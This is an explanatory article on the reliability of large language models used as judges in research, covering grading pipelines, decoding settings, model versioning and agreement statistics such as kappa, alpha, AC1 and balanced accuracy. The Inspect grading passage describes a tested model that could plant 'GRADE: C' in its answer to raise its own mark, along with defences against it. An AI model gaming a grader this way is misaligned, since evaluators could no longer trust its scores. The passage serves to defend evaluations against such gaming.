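# Reliability and reproducibility of language models used as judges in research

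## What does a language model judge do in a research pipeline?

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that researchers prompt to give a label, score or preference that a human coder or reviewer might otherwise give. Judges select papers for literature reviews, code interview answers, mark exams and grade the output of other language models, including in safety tests. The judge is normally one step in a pipeline, the fixed chain of prompts, models and parsing code that turns raw material into a study's data. The study's results then depend on the judge's labels, much as a survey's results depend on its questionnaire.

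Language models appeal to researchers as judges because they save time and money. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, estimate that an experienced human screener gets through about two titles and abstracts a minute, or 10,000 records in 83 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best of the 11 models they tested, would screen the same number in about three and a half minutes for $41. Researchers still need to check the labels. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that errors in the labels can bias a study's statistics even when the judge's accuracy looks high.

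### From item to label

A judge call starts with an item, such as an abstract, a transcript or a chatbot's answer to a question. The pipeline pastes the item into a template with instructions that describe the task, define the categories and fix the form of the reply. Most systems put the standing instructions in a "system prompt" and each new item in a "user prompt". A program sends the text to the model, usually through the provider's API, an interface that lets programs use the service. When the model replies, a piece of code called a parser searches the reply for the verdict and writes it into the data file as a label.

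*Model Grading*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, shows these steps. The template holds a question, the answer under test, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and the grading instructions. Under these instructions, the judge should reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The parser takes the last grade in the reply because the judge may write "GRADE: C" in the middle of its reasoning, and the answer under test may contain the same characters, perhaps put there by the tested model to raise its own mark. Inspect also surrounds each field with markers that carry a fresh random code, which a forged marker cannot match. Because these codes make every prompt slightly different, grading the same answers again may not reproduce the original grades exactly.

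The way a pipeline parses the judge's replies can change a result. A judge told to give a score from 0 to 2 may reply "two" or "this conversation scores a 2", and code that searches for a digit will miss the first. Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the reply into a set format, here one whole number and a text field for the reasoning. Some replies may still contain no usable verdict, and the pipeline needs a rule for them. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four answers, of which one was correct, one was incorrect, one crashed the scoring code and one had no grade that the parser could find. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two. If it counted the unreadable grade as incorrect, the accuracy would be one third. In literature screening, a rule that treats unreadable verdicts as exclusions would remove papers without any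 judgement on them.

Both UK AISI and Fang and colleagues call the judge a measurement instrument. This instrument is the whole chain, including the template and parser, and changing any part of it can change the labels.

### Labels, scores and preferences

Literature screening uses the simplest form of verdict, a class label. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judge received a title, an abstract and a list of criteria, and returned "relevant" or "irrelevant" with a short reason. A paper counted as relevant only if it met every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Experts labelled between 200 and 440 records for each of three topics in materials science. The team tested the models on those records, then ran GPT-5.6 Sol over the full collections. The model marked 4,515 of 14,595 records on machine learning in concrete research as relevant, about 31%, but only 15 of 2,533 on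 a method of lithium extraction, about 0.6%. These shares reflect the model's judgments, since the experts had read only the samples.

Text coding often requires the judge to give a score. Fang and colleagues use dialogues in which a scripted chatbot asks students to set a study goal for the week, and the judge rates the goal's specificity from 0 to 2. Under the rubric, "Prepare for the tutorial" earns 0. Specifying which tutorial and adding that the student will read all the materials earns 1, and naming the five assigned articles earns 2. One student wanted to catch up on geography reading, from the book or from friends' notes. The judge, a small model from Meta, gave this a 1, with the explanation that the student had set no amount of reading and no timeline. Unlike most class labels, scores have an order, so giving a 2 where an expert gives a 1 is a smaller mistake than giving a 2 where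 the expert gives a 0.

Researchers often grade model outputs by asking the judge for a preference between two answers, because they find it easier to compare answers than to write a marking scheme. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot explains medical leaflets more clearly than the old one. The judge receives a leaflet and both explanations, and returns A, B or a tie. The study's result is the share of leaflets on which the new version wins. That share doesn't measure how good either version is, and both could be poor. It can also depend on the order of the answers, since judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Careful researchers therefore run each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

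A judge can also assign class labels to model outputs, such as "correct" and "incorrect" in Inspect. Many safety tests have no reference answer, so the judge's instructions have to define the whole grading standard. In UK AISI's example, which tests for sycophancy (the tendency to confirm a user's false belief), the judge grades a response as correct if it pushes back on that belief.

### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

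A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. By Fang and colleagues' rule of thumb, 100 words of English make 120 to 150 tokens. From the text so far, the model computes a number *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. Fang and colleagues compare the calculation to logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, with thousands of possible outcomes in place of two. With temperature *T* included, the probability of token *i* is

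$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose a judge is about to give its verdict on an abstract, and at temperature 1 "include" has a probability of 0.6 and "exclude" 0.4. Over many runs, about six in ten would include the abstract. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero. Instead, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

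Greedy decoding should make the verdict consistent, but it doesn't make it correct. It also hides how close the decision was, because an abstract is marked "include" whether the probability of that verdict was 0.6 or 0.99. When the judge reasons before its verdict, the model makes this kind of choice hundreds of times, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. UK AISI advises researchers to run the grading several times even at temperature zero, because some disagreement between runs can remain.

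Inspect leaves the judge on the provider's default temperature, which is often 1.0, unless researchers set one. They cannot always set it to 0. GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so a script can contain "temperature = 0" to no effect. Li and colleagues reported using a temperature of 0 "whenever supported".

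### Snapshots, aliases and open weights

The model name in a script needs as much care as the temperature. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* recommends using snapshots to keep performance and behaviour consistent. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A team that sent half its abstracts to `chat-latest` on 5 August and the other half on 7 August would have used two different judges without changing its code.

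A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which follows the same pattern, is itself a fixed snapshot. Even with a fixed snapshot, the provider can still change the systems around the model, such as the safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Snapshots also have retirement dates, and once a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody else can use it.

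An open-weight model avoids that last problem. Anyone can download and store its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own hardware. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) further trained an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, small by current standards, for a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Larger models need expensive graphics processors and someone who knows how to run them, so many researchers rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company. Renting is convenient, but the company controls the system that runs the model. Fang and colleagues rent access in their tutorial, but they suggest moving to a local copy for a study that has to stay reproducible.

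### Four questions about the same judge

"Is the judge reliable?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Question | Term | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat itself? | Repeatability | Its verdicts from several runs on the same items with the same settings |
| Does it agree with people? | Judge–human agreement | Its labels and people's labels on the same items |
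| Is it measuring the right thing? | Validity | What the labels capture and what the study claims to measure |
| Can others obtain the same result later? | Replication | The published result and the result another team gets from the stored materials |

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares a judge that is consistent but wrong to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The study-goal judge made a similar error. With an early version of the prompt and temperature set to zero, it matched the experts' score on three of ten dialogues and scored the other seven exactly one point too high. Random variation would not push every error in the same direction. The judge's written reasons suggested a cause. It had praised one goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the rubric asked only about specificity. The poor agreement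 was therefore a sign of a validity problem, because the judge was scoring a broader concept than the one in the study. Fang and colleagues dealt with this by revising the prompt.

Good agreement between people and a judge does not establish validity either, because both can make the same mistake. If the reviewers and the judge both take the word "randomised" in an abstract as proof of a randomised trial, they will agree on papers whose full text shows that the trial was not randomised. Some qualities are also hard for either people or models to judge from the material. Fang and colleagues give the example of personality in social media posts.

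Replication can fail even when everything else is in order, for instance when the provider retires the model snapshot a year after publication. It can also succeed for a bad judge, since an archived open-weight model may produce the same wrong labels for every later team. Repeatability is the easiest of the four to test because it needs no human labels. If a judge gives contradictory labels to the same item, at least one must be wrong, but consistent labels don't answer the other three questions.

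### The example: 1,000 abstracts

Suppose a team is preparing a systematic review, a study that gathers the research on one question by an explicit procedure. Its database search returns 1,000 abstracts, and the team must decide whether to include each paper, which sends it on to a full reading, or exclude it. Human reviewers who apply the team's written criteria include 100 and exclude 900. This example uses the human decisions as the reference for checking the judge's, although they may contain errors. A real team would rarely have human decisions on all 1,000 abstracts, since it uses a judge to save that labour.

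The judge receives one title and abstract at a time, with the same criteria. The team names a fixed snapshot and sets the temperature to zero. The reply ends in INCLUDE or EXCLUDE, and the parser stores that word. At the rates Li and colleagues give, a person would take a little over eight hours to screen the 1,000 abstracts, while GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 20 seconds and cost about $4, with 120 requests running at once.

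The judge can make two kinds of error, with different consequences. If it includes an abstract that the reviewers would exclude, someone spends time on the paper before rejecting it. A paper that it wrongly excludes is lost to the review, because no later step in the pipeline recovers it. If there are 100 papers to find, each wrongful exclusion removes one per cent of the evidence that the review should rest on.

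## How is agreement between a model and people measured?

After people and the judge independently label the same items, researchers can measure their agreement with any of several coefficients, which can give very different values for the same data. In the running example, the judge includes 70 of the 100 abstracts that the reviewers included and 50 of the 900 that they excluded. The agreement is 0.59 by one common coefficient and 0.90 by another.

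### The 2-by-2 table

All the figures for the example come from four counts:

| | Judge includes | Judge excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers include | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Reviewers exclude | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching labels, here (70 + 850) / 1,000, or 92%. This is only two points higher than the score of a judge that excludes every abstract without reading it. That judge would agree with the reviewers on 900 abstracts, or 90%, but would find none of the papers they included.

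Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by treating relevant and irrelevant abstracts separately. The judge includes 70 of the 100 relevant abstracts, so its sensitivity is 0.70. It excludes 850 of the 900 irrelevant ones, so its specificity is 0.944. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and report it with precision, the share of included abstracts that are relevant. The judge's precision is 70 out of 120, or 0.58.

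A reviewer would care most about the 30 relevant papers that the judge excluded, since the review loses them for good. They barely lower percent agreement, because the judge also correctly excluded 850 papers, many of which were easy to rule out.

Sensitivity and specificity only make sense if one set of labels serves as the reference. When two people screen the same abstracts, neither set of labels is the reference, so researchers use coefficients that measure how much the two people agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

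### Three ways to allow for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, starts from two raters whose labels have nothing to do with each other. The reviewers include 10% of abstracts and the judge 12%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would include an abstract 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of the time and both would exclude it 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 of the time. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the sum, 0.804. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement, kappa is

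$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} = 0.59$$

The judge's agreement with people exceeded chance by 0.116 out of a possible 0.196, which gives a kappa of 0.59. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

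$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The numerator measures how much the raters actually disagree, and the denominator how much they would disagree by chance. To find $D_e$, put the labels of both raters into one pool and draw two at random. The example has 2,000 labels, of which 220 are inclusions and 1,780 exclusions, so two draws differ with probability 0.196. The observed disagreement is 0.08, and alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.196 = 0.59.

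Alpha and kappa are almost equal here because the judge and the reviewers include similar numbers of abstracts. They differ more when one rater uses a label much more often than the other. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa can be higher when raters differ in this way. If two raters each include half of the items and agree on 60% of them, kappa is 0.20. If one included 70% and the other 30%, and they still agreed on 60%, kappa would rise to 0.31 even though one rater was now clearly more lenient. Alpha would stay at about 0.20, because half of the two raters' combined labels would still be inclusions.

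The statistician Kilem Gwet rejects the idea that chance affects every item. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters know the answer for some items and guess on the rest. If at least one rater guesses between two labels, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of items that the raters include. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of it gives the chance agreement for his coefficient, AC1:

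$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.11 \times 0.89 = 0.196$$

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.196}{1 - 0.196} = 0.90$$

AC1 and kappa use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is 92% for both, so the difference between kappa's 0.59 and AC1's 0.90 comes entirely from the chance estimate, which is 80.4% for kappa and 19.6% for AC1.

### Several raters, missing labels and ordered scales

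The choice of coefficient also depends on the data. The first four rows below follow a comparison in the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter.

| Coefficient | Raters | Labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered classes | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered classes or scores | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any number | Unordered classes | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Any of these | Yes |
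| AC1 (AC2 for ordered scales) | Any number | Unordered classes (AC2: ordered classes or scores) | Not in the original formula |
| Intraclass correlation | Any number | Scores | Not in the basic formula |

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated when labels are missing because it uses whatever pairs of labels an item has. In a worked example by Krippendorff, four observers label 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item is excluded because it has only one label, which can't be paired, and the other 11 are kept.

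For ordered scales, alpha weights each disagreement by its size. With interval scores the weight is the squared distance, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how strong a political challenger looked in 40 newspaper articles, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Alpha was 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.76 when they were weighted for the order of the scale, because most were only one step apart. A team could calculate both and report the higher. In the handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet accepts different weights for different purposes, provided that researchers choose them before the experiment.

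Even with a coefficient that allows many raters, it is better to calculate human–human and judge–human agreement separately than to pool the judge with the people. If three human coders and one judge are pooled, three of the six pairs of raters contain no judge, and good agreement in those pairs would hide some of the judge's errors.

### A judge that is always a point too generous

Many studies compare a judge's scores with human scores by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line, but not whether the scores are equal. If people give five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though the judge's scores are all one point higher.

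The intraclass correlation counts such a shift as an error. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

In the essay example, the variance between items is 2.5. The two raters' average scores are 3 and 4, so the variance between raters is 0.5, and the error variance is zero. The "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation is therefore 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. Statistical software also offers a "consistency" version, which leaves out the variance between raters and would give 1 for this judge, as Pearson's correlation does. For two raters, Hayes and Krippendorff equate interval alpha with the original form of the intraclass correlation, so the difference between the raters' averages lowers alpha too.

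The intraclass correlation can fall when the items' scores are closer together, even if the judge's error stays the same. If people had scored the five essays 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge had again added one point to each, the variance between items would be 0.3 and the coefficient 0.38. A study should therefore also report the average difference between judge and human scores, which is one point in both examples.

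Whether a constant shift matters depends on how the researchers use the scores. It does not change the ranking of the essays. But if the pass mark in the first example is 5, people pass one essay and the judge passes two, so the reported pass rate doubles.

### The dispute over kappa when one label is rare

Researchers have argued for decades about whether kappa is fair when nearly all items belong to one class. Gwet gives an example in which two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the negative value a paradox because the raters seem to agree well.

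The running example shows how a label's rarity affects each coefficient. In the table below, the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.70 and its specificity at 0.944, and only the share of relevant abstracts changes. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Relevant abstracts | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
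| 10% | 92% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Kappa's critics can point to the last row, where the coefficient falls sharply although the judge's error rates are the same. Its defenders can cite the same row, because a low coefficient is a reasonable description of a judge whose "include" decisions would usually be wrong. With 10 relevant abstracts among 1,000, the judge would include 62, and only seven of those would be relevant.

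In the handbook chapter, Gwet argues for AC1 on the grounds that raters classify textbook cases with little or no error and guess only on the hard ones. Kappa's chance term treats every decision as a possible guess. This objection to kappa is fair for a screening task with hundreds of obviously irrelevant abstracts, because raters don't exclude a paper on high-energy physics from a review of asthma treatments by chance.

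Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as possible given how often they use each label. If each rater says "yes" to 90% of items, they must agree on at least 80%, because their "no" labels cover at most 20%. At 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke attribute this to AC1's chance term, $2\pi(1-\pi)$. When both raters say "yes" to a proportion $\pi$ of items, this term is the probability that they would *disagree* if they labeled independently, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. They also dismiss Gwet's proof that AC1 has less bias than kappa, because Gwet measures bias against a "true" value that comes from his own model of guessing.

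For screening, Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument. AC1 is 0.89 for the judge that excludes all 1,000 abstracts and 0.90 for the one that finds 70 papers, so it is of little use to a review team. Kappa for the first judge is 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, would drop both coefficients when the task is to choose an LLM judge. They argue that if trusted reference labels exist, the question is how accurate the judge is, and a correction for chance has no purpose. They start from studies that use a judge to compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. If the true rate is $x$, the judge reports on average

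$$y = \text{sensitivity} \times x + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - x)$$

The difference between two models' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. In the running example, J is 0.64, so the judge would report a true gap of 10 percentage points as 6.4. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order on a more familiar scale.

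Collot and colleagues compared metrics for choosing a judge in 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, against 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1, an average of precision and recall. The simulation drew the judges' error rates from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many judges were no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be different among judges that a laboratory would seriously consider.

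They also give a real case with 83 safety violations among 1,000 responses. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) and kappa (0.42 versus 0.38), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, a trade-off many safety teams would accept.

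Balanced accuracy also gives the two kinds of error a fixed relative weight, whatever the review team's priorities. In the running example, one percentage point of sensitivity is one paper and one point of specificity is nine abstracts, so balanced accuracy counts a lost paper as equal to nine needless readings. A review team might consider it as bad as fifty. Two judges can both have a balanced accuracy of 0.80 but make different errors. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1.00 loses 40 papers. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 loses only five, but sends 315 irrelevant papers to a full reading.

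The main reason to publish the whole table is that readers can use its four counts to calculate any coefficient and weight the errors as they see fit, but they can't recover the counts from kappa alone. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the full table and the error rates for each class. They warn that their argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, for instance because the judge favours answers from related models.

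### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Papers often describe kappa using labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.59, which is "moderate", but it would be "substantial" if the judge had found three more relevant papers.

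Many authors now apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1 as well, which makes agreement look better. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a clinical study that Gwet co-authored, reports both statistics for diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so agreement on the same diagnoses went from "moderate" to "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to this practice because Landis and Koch wrote their scale for kappa.

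The other common threshold is 0.8, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 are considered tolerable. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace its use in computational linguistics to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. That is a sensible rule of thumb for content analysis in the 1970s, but it has no obvious bearing on how many papers a literature review can acceptably miss.

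Reidsma and Carletta also showed that no single agreement threshold suits every kind of error. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added coding mistakes and trained a classifier on the result. When the mistakes were random, the classifier could learn the true pattern even from labels with a low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and tests against the coder's labels made the classifier look better than it was. If the features were only weakly related to the true labels, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. An LLM judge can easily overuse a label in the same way, so it helps to compare how often the judge and the people use each label before looking at any coefficient.

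A statistically significant coefficient can still indicate weak agreement. Software often reports that kappa is significantly greater than zero, but this only means that the labels are related. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this test irrelevant because researchers need to know whether the remaining disagreement is small enough for their purpose. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a page from the University of York, likewise says that how much agreement is enough depends on how the assessment will be used.

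### How many items does it take?

A team that checks its judge on a sample needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far the result might be off because of the items that happened to be in the sample. For percent agreement, sensitivity and specificity, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With a proportion $p$ from $n$ randomly chosen items, and $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

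$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For kappa, a rough interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

Suppose that the review team labels a random sample of its abstracts and gets results as close as possible to those for the full set. The 95% intervals would be:

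| Abstracts labelled | Percent agreement (92%) | Kappa (0.59) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% to 97% | 0.21 to 0.98 | 23% to 88% (3 of 5 found) |
| 100 | 85% to 96% | 0.32 to 0.86 | 40% to 89% (7 of 10 found) |
| 400 | 89% to 94% | 0.46 to 0.73 | 55% to 82% (28 of 40 found) |

Fifty abstracts are enough to show that the judge usually agrees with the reviewers, but little else. Kappa could be anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect". Its intervals are wide because the formula divides by $1-p_e$, which is only 0.196 here. Using four times as many items would roughly halve their width.

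Published tables of sample sizes can make a small sample seem adequate. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, used such a table to arrive at a sample of 59 cases. That number gives a 90% chance of showing that kappa is above 0.50, if the table's assumptions about kappa's true value hold, but it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. With 59 abstracts, kappa in the running example would be uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction.

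When there are many raters, gaps or an ordered scale, researchers usually get the interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculate the coefficient, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The free package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) does this for alpha and accepts missing labels. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples and found an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around their alpha of 0.76. However, they resampled pairs of ratings, and several pairs come from the same article. Resampling whole articles would keep those pairs together and would probably give a wider interval.

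Sensitivity is the hardest figure to estimate precisely, because only the relevant abstracts count towards it. The team needs 100 relevant abstracts to estimate it to within about nine percentage points. At 10% relevance, that means labelling about 1,000 abstracts, the entire collection. Checking only the judge's inclusions doesn't help, because the relevant abstracts it missed are all among its 880 exclusions. A random sample of 100 exclusions would contain three or four of the 30 missed abstracts on average. If the team samples inclusions and exclusions at different rates, it also has to weight each group back to its true share of the collection, or the calculated sensitivity will be wrong.

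## How well do current models agree with people?

An LLM judge's agreement with people depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks (fixed sets of labelled test items). OpenAI's GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.75 on one benchmark, 0.45 on another and 0.31 on the third.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

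In MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, but the labels record different things. MT-Bench contains open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its labels are the preferences of human experts. JudgeBench covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels show which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

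| Benchmark | Items | Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Expert preference | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Correct answer | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Chosen answer | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are on average less than 0.01 apart in kappa, and a kappa from 2,391 items is uncertain by about ±0.03. MT-Bench also barely separates old models from new ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a kappa of about 0.45 on MT-Bench, but their kappas on JudgeBench are 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. MT-Bench scores would be of little help to a team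 choosing a judge to mark exam answers.

Norman and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2026, and providers have since released stronger models. The researchers also switched off or restricted the tested models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. Some judges might do better with reasoning on, particularly on mathematics and code.

### Ties and the 39-point gap

Norman and colleagues most strongly emphasize what they call "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, with an average gap of 39 points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

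The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie) in roughly equal numbers. With that figure,

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.775$$

and the correction for chance takes off only 7.5 points. To bring 85% down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which would require one label to be far more common than the others.

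Ties are a more likely cause. Norman and colleagues excluded comparisons that the experts called ties from raw agreement. Kappa appears to include them, since a chance level of one third only makes sense with three labels, but the paper doesn't state this outright. In that case, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% raw agreement on all items, which Norman and colleagues compare with 85% on the items where the experts had a preference.

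*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49.

By a rough calculation, ties could account for 22 of the 39 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If nobody could call a tie, and A and B were equally common, chance agreement would be one half, and raw agreement would exceed kappa by exactly the judge's error rate. The error rate averaged 17% on MT-Bench, so chance would account for the other 17 points. The same calculation predicts gaps of 9 and 21 points on the other two benchmarks, close to the actual gaps of about 10 and 24. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would allow an exact answer.

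Measured agreement can depend heavily on whether ties are counted. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 43.8% of comparisons when ties counted, for a kappa of 0.15. Dropping ties from both the human and model labels raised agreement to 73% and kappa to 0.46. People called about 40% of the comparisons ties, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of the queries. A judge that calls so few ties will disagree with people on nearly every comparison they call a tie, however good its other verdicts are.

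Whether to count ties when measuring agreement depends on how a study uses the verdicts. If a laboratory reports only how often its new chatbot wins when there is a winner, agreement without ties is the relevant figure, but ties matter if it wants to know whether the new version differs from the old one at all. In both cases, readers need the tie rates of the judge and of the human raters.

### How well the experts agree with each other

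A kappa of 0.48 is low, but people agree with each other only about that much on the same benchmark, MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 experts, mostly graduate students, who agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.45. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 between people on MT-Bench, and between 0.24 and 0.43 for four judges against people. It isn't settled whether good judges match the experts on MT-Bench or fall slightly short.

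Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that people were unanimous on only 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons. No judge can agree with everyone on the rest, which may be why 21 very different judges had such similar scores. Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreement is therefore a matter of taste or human error, although a fluent explanation may also have swayed experts who were right the first time.

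People agree with each other far more on other material. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used 1,994 items with three human labels each, and the average kappa between people was 0.80. Of the 54 model judges, 27 reached the human level. Another nine had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores but failed the test on kappa, which can happen when a judge ranks answers well but consistently scores them too high.

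### Judging by a written rubric

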